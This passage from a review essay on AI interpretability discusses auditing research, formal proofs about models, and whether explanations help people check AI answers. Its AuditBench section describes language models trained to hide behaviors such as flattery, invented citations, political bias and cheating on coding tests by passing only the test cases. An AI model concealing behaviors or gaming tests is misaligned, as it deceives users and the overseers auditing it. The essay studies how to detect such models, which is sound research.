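The image models in that experiment are small and old. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors that the model does not disclose when asked. These behaviors include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

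The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model in ordinary chat, with or without an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An AI judge counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, let it prompt the model in other ways, such as by writing the first words of the model's answer. Success rates with these tools were almost the same, at 34.5% to 35.0%, apparently because the agent used them rarely or badly. When a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the same three tools, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, the best results in the study.

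The effect of white-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activations, depended on how the team had trained the models. In the group of models that was easiest to investigate, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In a second group they made little difference, and in the other two they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One tool that was supposed to make models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false reports.

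In one case, a white-box tool helped the agent decide what to test. A group of models had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labeled features, it succeeded in 8 of 16. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it used the second model's varied prompts instead of the autoencoder.

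The agent often had more trouble using a clue than finding one. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with black-box evidence, and expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

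These success rates may not apply to faults that nobody planted. The team notes that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, and Karvonen and colleagues found that similar tools did not help predict behavior that arose naturally. A failed search is also weak evidence that a model is safe. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool raised it more than 2.1 points above chat alone.

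### Is testing enough?

Results like these strengthen the case for testing systems directly instead of explaining them. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people who treat the lack of an explanation as the problem itself overlook other ways to reach goals like fairness. For instance, a regulator who suspects that a bank's model discriminates could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic group and compare the scores.

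Medicine offers the strongest examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Evidence that these drugs worked was enough. Plausible explanations, however, have done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted it. Insisting on an explainable model when it is less accurate may lead to deaths, and some writers have called this insistence a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge. On the testing view, a hospital should test the knee model on patients like its own, approve it for only that use, and not worry about heatmaps.

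This view can even account for the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The model was right about who tended to die under the usual care. It would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed care, because its data could not support that purpose. In the terms used above, it would pass verification as a predictor of deaths and fail validation as a guide to treatment. Still, somebody had to notice the problem, and tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because the pattern held in those records too.

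The main reply to the testing view is that tests cover only the cases somebody foresaw, and an explanation may suggest a case that nobody did. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote holds that a model's opacity matters where it could undermine the model's performance beyond the data it was tested on or the decisions clinicians make with it. Grote compares explanation with reliabilism, which bases trust on a good track record. The knee model has an excellent track record, but all of it comes from a hospital with tags, so it doesn't show how well the model would work without them.

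The reply is right about the limits of tests, but the two experiments give it only modest support. Adebayo and colleagues' participants were in the situation it describes, with a fault they didn't suspect, and the explanations mostly left them undecided. The direct test in that study, adding the tag and counting the changes, identified the faulty models easily, but only because the researchers knew what to add. In *AuditBench*, the sparse autoencoder did suggest a useful test, but a second model that wrote varied prompts suggested more, which weakens the claim that tests cover only what a person foresaw. For the knee model, it makes sense to test on images from several hospitals first, then use explanations to look for the cause of any drop in accuracy, and confirm each suspicion with another test.

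Explanations may be more useful for repairing a fault than for finding it. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied small networks designed so that engineers can convert them into readable Python code. One network had to replace each number in a list with how often it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. It processed every list in its test sample correctly, but an automated verifier then found that it replaced each number in a list of seven 4s with 6 instead of 7. The team read the code and found that the network counted to seven correctly but had no label for the answer 7, because none of its training examples had needed one.

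The team added examples with larger counts and retrained. With one to seven numbers per list and six possible values for each, there are

6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922

possible lists, and all five retrained networks got every one right. A network with the original training had failed on 42. If a tester had drawn 1,000 lists evenly at random, the chance of missing all 42 would have been

(1 − 42 / 335,922)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88.

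The verifier found the fault, and reading the code helped to fix it. But readable code did not guarantee a repair. On a harder task, listing numbers from most to least frequent, the original network got 83% of individual output symbols right but only 16% of complete answers. Lee and colleagues traced one error to a correct count that the network had weighted badly. A later, larger network, trained on more and different data, gave a new wrong answer to the same list, again because it had weighted a correct count badly.

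### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Running a model on every possible input, as Lee and colleagues did, proves exactly how accurate it is, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a model could shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a model's parameters, the procedure it has learned.

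They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are

64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

possible inputs. From the parameters, the team worked out that the models give each number a weight that depends on its size, and copy the numbers with the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

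Knowing this structure lets a proof skip most of the inputs. The output depends on a weighted blend of the four numbers, and the team proved that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The proof then checks a multiple of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs are possible because a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the model handles the whole group as badly as its worst member.

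| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simple inputs | The model's division into separate parts | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | The full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking only the simple inputs takes about four million (2²²) times fewer operations than running every input, and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores ten small effects, each of which could shift the score by up to 0.1. In practice most of them may cancel out, but unless the explanation shows why, the proof has to allow for a total shift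 of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unexplained "noise" as the main obstacle to short proofs about larger models.

They also found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) had already used them this way on networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups. It obtained guarantees for a large share of the networks, and many of the others turned out not to work as the explanation described.

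Another follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), addressed a type of layer that earlier work had described only by listing its output for every input, which saves no work in a proof. Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. The procedure works in principle for any model that has a crosscoder, but so far only its guarantees for individual layers are informative. Accumulated error makes the guarantee for a whole model empty, even for a small one that writes simple stories.

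Researchers can also change a model to make it easier to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) began with a network about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and replaced the parts that solvers handle badly. For the task of closing a quotation with the correct single or double mark, Somani also replaced part of the learned mechanism with a short written program. A solver then proved that the resulting pathway produces the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small disturbances to its final internal values don't change the result. The full set of checks took 67 seconds. The guarantee covers the rebuilt network on those prompts, and Somani makes no claim about the original network. For the very similar task of closing a bracket correctly, no small pathway was exactly right, and the exact version needed all 144 of the network's attention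 heads, the units that move information between words.

Other work proves claims about explanations rather than about performance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for parts of vision models, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does it for the features that researchers read from language models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proofs based on explanations and proofs about them are both still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

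Gross and colleagues suggested accepting something weaker than proof, by assuming that unexplained errors are typical rather than as bad as possible. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a step in this direction by estimating a simple network's average output without running the network on any sample inputs. For wide networks, this needs less computation than sampling. The same approach can estimate the probability of rare outputs, which an ordinary test would be likely to miss. So far the result applies to untrained networks with random parameters, so the engineer cannot yet use it to estimate how often a trained model will fail.

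## When can a person use an explanation to check an AI's answer?

An engineer can test the knee model on thousands of images, but a radiologist diagnosing one patient wants to know whether the model is right about that knee. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves her decision only to the extent that it lets her determine whether the model is right. They think most explanations don't, which would account for the many experiments in which explanations failed to help. Their argument is about AI-advised decisions, in which an AI makes a recommendation about a single case and a person decides.

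### Doing better together

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people identified birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers were right 90% of the time. In a second task in the same experiment, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI again scored 73%. People with the AI's advice scored 69%, so they would have done better by copying the AI every time.

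People can err by accepting a wrong recommendation, which is overreliance, or by rejecting a correct one, which is underreliance. If the knee model is wrong about 20 patients and the radiologist accepts 8 of those answers, her rate of overreliance is 8 / 20 = 40%. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A radiologist in a hurry, for example, may accept an answer she doesn't much trust. A low rate of overreliance is not enough, since someone who rejects every answer never overrelies but gets nothing from the AI.

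### Mazes, certificates and film reviews

Fok and Weld's argument starts with a person who gets only a recommendation from an AI. If she always accepts the recommendation, the pair is as accurate as the AI, and if she always ignores it, she is as accurate as she was alone. To do better than both, she must be able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so that she can accept the former and reject the latter. People who know a subject well can sometimes do this unaided, as the bird experiment suggests. Otherwise an explanation might help, but only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

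In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI answers whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the path it has found. A person can follow the highlighted path in seconds, even though finding one can mean trying dozens of dead ends. If the path never crosses a wall, the AI's "yes" is correct, however the AI arrived at it.

Computer scientists know this gap between finding and checking from a class of problems called NP-complete. One of them is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. A network of 50 points has

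3⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10²³

possible colorings, and nobody knows a method that is efficient for all large networks. But once someone proposes a coloring, anyone can check it by looking at each connection once. Computer scientists call the proposed coloring a certificate. Mazes are far easier for a computer than this, but for a person the highlighted path plays the same role.

Such checks often work in only one direction. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, that path is bad, but the maze may still have a good one. And when the AI answers that there is no path, it has no path to highlight. (It could highlight an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit, which would settle the matter, but that is a different explanation.)

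The explanation also has to fit the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which has the shortest route. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show whether another exit has a shorter one. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough for complementary performance. This seems optimistic, because the person could compare the three lengths but couldn't easily tell whether the AI had missed a shorter route.

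The same style of explanation can be conclusive for one task and useless for another. If someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born, it might answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If she asks whether a film review is positive, the AI might answer "yes" and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. She would have to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

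A radiologist who sees a heatmap on a knee X-ray still has to examine the knee to check the AI's answer, whether the heatmap highlights the joint or a metal tag. For some questions, no explanation could let a person verify the answer. Whether an applicant will repay a loan, for example, depends partly on future events that neither the bank nor the model can know.

Psychologists had already studied the same problem in groups of people. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos introduced the idea of demonstrability in 1980, meaning how far someone who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. It has four conditions:

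- The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics.
- The group has enough information to reach a solution.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

In a 1986 study of mathematical problems, Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it. Answers to questions of judgment or taste can't be demonstrated in this way. Fok and Weld compare the AI to the member with the answer. The knee model's answer often can't be demonstrated, because an X-ray may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis.

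### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld support the thesis with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, including the experiments on apartment prices and on the fat content of meals. For each result, they list whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the people and the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Complementary performance | Results | Explanations | Rated as enabling verification |
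|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 19 feature attribution, 2 written reasons | None |
| Unclear | 3 | Highlighted words, written reasons, similar images | None |
| Yes | 5 | 4 written reasons, 1 highlighted paths | All 5 |

In the three unclear cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. But so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

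The ratings match the results perfectly, which is a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld rated the explanations themselves and already knew the results. For example, two of the rows describe experiments in which the AI gave written reasons for its answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. One experiment failed and the other succeeded, and only the successful one was rated "enables verification." The different rating might be justified, since only in the successful experiment could people question the AI interactively. But someone who knows which experiment worked can nearly always find a difference that seems to explain it.

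The failures also mostly involve predictions about people, prices or images, while the successes involve quizzes, reading questions and mazes. Any other difference between these two groups of tasks could explain the results in the table equally well.

A fair test would use several raters who hadn't seen the results and report how often they agreed. Better still, researchers could measure how checkable an explanation is by showing one group of people the AI's answers with explanations, asking only whether each answer is right, and recording accuracy and time. They would then use these measurements to predict which explanations will produce complementary performance in a new experiment with different people.

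Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the thesis on theoretical grounds. They imagine a perfect reasoner who sees everything the model sees. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction gives this reasoner no new information. Explanations can therefore help only because real people fail to use all the information they have. An explanation may help them use it without showing whether the answer is right. For example, a notice that a model is often unreliable doesn't confirm any particular answer, but it may lead a radiologist to rely on her own reading.

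Their reanalysis of two older experiments from the table gives this objection some support. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer. They most likely helped because the AI was much better than people at this task, so anything that made people accept its answers more often would have improved their accuracy. People working with the AI still didn't outperform the AI alone. So Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can improve a person's decisions without enabling verification, but Fok and Weld's narrower claim about outperforming both the person and the AI alone still holds.

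In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues show that most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using in their unaided decisions. Researchers could have calculated this from a small pilot study before testing any explanations on people. The calculation also avoids the problem with the table, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how checkable an explanation is.

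### The price of checking a maze

Of the five successes, the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) test most directly whether the effort of checking matters. The researchers proposed that people overrely on an AI because checking takes effort, and that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain.

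In five studies, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot study. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so an attentive person could always catch the mistake.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, though the team had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 grids. On 50 by 50 grids, it reduced overreliance, and accuracy was higher than with the suggestion alone. This fits the team's idea, because the highlighted path saves much more effort in a maze that takes minutes to solve than in one people can solve at a glance.

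The team then varied the explanation. Some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which contain the same information but are tedious to follow. They overrelied more than people with highlighted paths, and about as much as people with no explanation. For another group, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a single wrong answer, but there were only 15 people in this group.

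Money mattered too. In the fourth study a correct answer earned either 1 cent or 50 cents, and people overrelied less when it earned 50. Assume, to keep the sum simple, that checking always leads to the right exit and that people who skip it are wrong 20% of the time. Checking is then worth an average of

0.20 × 1 = 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate, and 0.20 × 50 = 10 cents at the high rate.

Few people will trace a long path to earn a fifth of a cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

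These experiments are now dated as evidence about AI. They used no real model, and the researchers scripted explanations that exposed every error, which a heatmap doesn't do. Their findings about people are more likely to last, although Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that solving mazes for small payments is a low-stakes task that some participants enjoyed. A doctor has much more to lose from a mistake, but usually has nothing as easy to check as whether a path crosses a maze wall.

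### Good decisions and lucky ones

The maze studies counted a failure whenever someone accepted a suggestion that turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. It works for mazes, but they consider it a bad standard where chance plays a part. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI recommends approving both, and the loan officer approves them. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she had no way of knowing which borrower would default.

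Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts a recommendation because the AI can be expected to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, she should accept its answer when in doubt, even in the rare case where it is wrong. What she should expect depends on what she knows. If she knows only the AI's overall record, her best strategy is to follow whichever of them is usually better, so she can't outperform both herself and the AI working alone. If she also knows where the AI fails, she can do better by using her own judgment in those cases. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who leave the camera's exposure on automatic but take over when there is snow.

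Neither kind of reliance tells how well the pair will do. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations are so good that people can always tell whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate, accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves. Their expected accuracies are

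Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82,

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55.

Both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the outcome-graded standard, yet Avery is far more accurate. Both also achieve complementary performance with a terrible AI, which illustrates the thesis most clearly. The gains are small, though, at 2 points for Avery and 5 for Blake. They also assume that the AI is as likely to be right on images that Avery and Blake would get wrong as on the others. If the AI were right only on images they would get right anyway, they would gain nothing despite checking many wrong answers.

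### Diagnoses

In medicine, it is hard to use an explanation to check an AI's answer, because doctors often can't confirm a diagnosis right away. A radiologist may have to wait for a biopsy or to see whether the treatment works.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment similar to the knee example. Malcom and Smith describe it for a general audience in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The team gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from models the team had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia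 in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models made clinicians' diagnoses much less accurate, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2 or so points of accuracy, with a margin of error from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The version of the article published by e-HAIL, the university's program for AI in health, shows one of the X-rays. Its heatmap highlights bones outside the lungs, which indicate a patient's age but not pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

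This is what Fok and Weld's thesis would predict, since a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model, not what is wrong with the patient. The result is even worse in one respect, because a clinician who noticed the highlighted bones could have ignored the model and been right 73% of the time, as before. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

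Other medical experiments have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports on 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. This gain was significant, but 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

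The largest recent gain comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4, either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

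Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists evaluate the advice, but their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. The reasoning therefore looks safer than a list, but no better than a diagnosis alone at helping radiologists catch mistakes.

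Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. The gain remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for this difference. It was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also removed cases in which the advice could make the most difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so no group achieved complementary performance. The next section covers further problems with explanations written by language models.

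### Hundreds of experiments together

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, show how common this pattern is. They measure effects in standard deviations, written as *g*. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of *g* = 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Which of the two was better at the task mattered much more. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also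 good at judging when to trust the AI.

The same three researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers. AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Overall, people working with AI again do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effects allow the second comparison. This time, explanations are associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, because experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The larger gains also aren't evidence of complementary performance, since people who accept more of a strong AI's answers would show the same improvement.

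Neither meta-analysis tests Fok and Weld's thesis, because neither separates explanations that people can check from those they can't. If checkable explanations are as rare as Fok and Weld believe, the average effect across all explanations would be near zero even if the thesis were true. AutoAnalysis already records many features of each experiment. Also rating whether people can check each explanation, without knowing the results, would come close to the fair test described above.

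### Beyond the single decision

Fok and Weld limit their thesis to people deciding one case at a time. They expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing, where an explanation doesn't have to prove any one answer right. They also accept that someone who uses a system for months may learn where it tends to fail by reading accurate explanations, even if no single explanation is enough to tell whether an answer is right.

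They mention one more exception, for cases where the law requires a person to make the decision but the AI is better at it. There, an explanation that merely persuades people to accept the AI's answers could improve the results. A hospital that relied on this would be using explanations to make its doctors agree with the model, and in Jabbour's experiment clinicians were already too ready to agree with biased models.

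## Do language models' explanations help readers catch wrong answers?

A language model explains its answers in ordinary English, and the explanation usually reads just as well when the answer is wrong. Unlike a heatmap, it doesn't look as if it needs interpreting. A person's clear explanation is some evidence that they understand the subject, because people who don't tend to be vague or muddled. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so a reader can't take ease of reading as a sign that an answer is right, or even that she could check it.

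Language models' explanations are arguments for an answer and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. If Fok and Weld are right, such an argument improves a reader's decision only to the extent that it helps her determine whether the answer is correct. Several recent experiments measure how often explanations help readers do this.

### A score that gives no credit for agreeing

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a model's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The share of answers that readers judge correctly would be a poor measure, because if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, a reader who accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time without reading the justifications. Some answers are also so easy to judge that readers don't need the justification.

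The team therefore has a rater judge each answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the justification. The answer is right or wrong, and the rater accepts or rejects it before seeing the justification, which makes four groups. For each group, the team calculates the share *s* of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The balanced verifiability score is the average of the four shares:

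score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4.

The table shows the score for two imaginary raters who learn nothing from the justifications, and for a real model, Tulu 3.1, on grade-school arithmetic problems.

| The answer, and the rater's verdict without the justification | Rater who accepts everything | Rater who never changes a verdict | Tulu 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0.830 |
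| Right, rejected | 1 | 0 | 0.897 |
| Right, accepted | 1 | 1 | 0.974 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.839 |

A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 however often the model is right, because the two groups of wrong answers count as much as the two groups of right ones. Flipping a coin also gives 0.5. To score well, a model needs justifications that help the rater catch wrong answers they would otherwise accept, without leading them to change verdicts that were already correct.

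### Better models with more convincing mistakes

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small AI models as raters. They took 200 questions from each of five collections, two in mathematics and three in general knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues began with post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It greatly improved accuracy in two small open models. Tulu 3.1's accuracy on the arithmetic problems, for example, rose from 32% to 88%. They conclude that post-training did not consistently improve verifiability, but the detailed results in their appendix show that the finished models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher on verifiability than the versions before post-training in all eight combinations of model and question set.

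Nearly all of this gain came from right answers, which became easier to confirm. The trend went the other way for wrong answers that raters had rejected on their own. In all eight combinations, raters who read the finished model's justification were less likely to stand by their rejection than raters who read the earlier version's. A reader who mainly wants to catch mistakes would gain little from the higher score.

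Less encouragingly, among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the small model OLMo 2 got 56% right and scored 0.65, while the much larger Grok-4 got 72% right and scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the wrong answers that raters had rejected without justifications, they accepted 80% after reading Grok-4's justifications and 16% after reading OLMo 2's.

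Part of that 80% may reflect haste, because the AI raters could reason in writing before judging an answer alone but had to give an immediate verdict when they also saw the justification. Haste can't explain the gap between the two models, since the procedure was the same for both. The gap more likely arises because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where a small rater has trouble finding the flaw. A human reader would probably have the same trouble when consulting a model that knows more than she does.

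The mathematical results for the strongest models are less reliable. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of one set of competition problems right, so half of its score rests on very few wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on those problems. It got 90% right and had the best score of the seven models (0.83), so accuracy and checkable justifications can go together. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and their exact scores are a poor guide to current models.

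### Rewording, and adding information

If fluent writing hides mistakes, a different style might reveal them. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler language, without changing the content. On the arithmetic problems, each new style lowered the score for all three models, by up to 0.08. On the other questions, the effects were small and inconsistent.

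They also tried adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least confident about. This usually raised the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every answer often worked just as well, so the models' confidence was apparently a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Two methods that added information did better. In one, a model compares an answer with several other answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised the score in all six mathematical tests, by 0.02 to 0.08, but had no consistent effect on factual questions. A model's arithmetic errors tend to vary from one answer to the next, but it may repeat a wrong fact in every answer.

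For factual questions, the team had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the justification. The rewritten version included a visible note wherever a claim was false or impossible to confirm. The score rose in all six tests, by 0.03 to 0.09. Zhu and colleagues conclude that readers need outside information rather than better wording. This seems right, but the raters could not check the stronger model's notes, so the method is only as reliable as that model.

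### Can AI raters stand in for people?

To validate the AI raters, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged answers to 16 of 40 competition problems, half with a justification and half without. Half the answers in the full set were wrong. The students had three to four minutes per problem and no scratch paper, and they were paid more if they judged more answers correctly.

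The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justifications and 80.9% with them. With 152 judgments in each condition, that is a difference of about four judgments, too small to show that the justifications did harm, but they clearly didn't help much. The students could evidently judge most of the answers without them, which left little room for improvement.

The results were very different for AI raters that had to answer at once, which were right 55.0% of the time without justifications and 84.8% with them. A researcher who relied on these raters would have concluded that the justifications were extremely useful. When the raters could reason first and saw the answer without the justification, they were right 85.0% of the time, much like the students, so the team used this setup in its other experiments.

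Even then, the match with the students was only moderate. The team measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The AI raters averaged 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them. If two raters each accept half of the answers, a kappa of 0.50 means they agree on

0.50 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) = 75%

of them. That is probably good enough to compare models on mathematical problems like these. It is weaker support for the results on factual questions, where the team made no comparison with people.

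### Readers who can't solve the problem

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had to depend on the explanation. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

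The study split participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working-out that the model writes before it answers, and the third saw a short summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against it.

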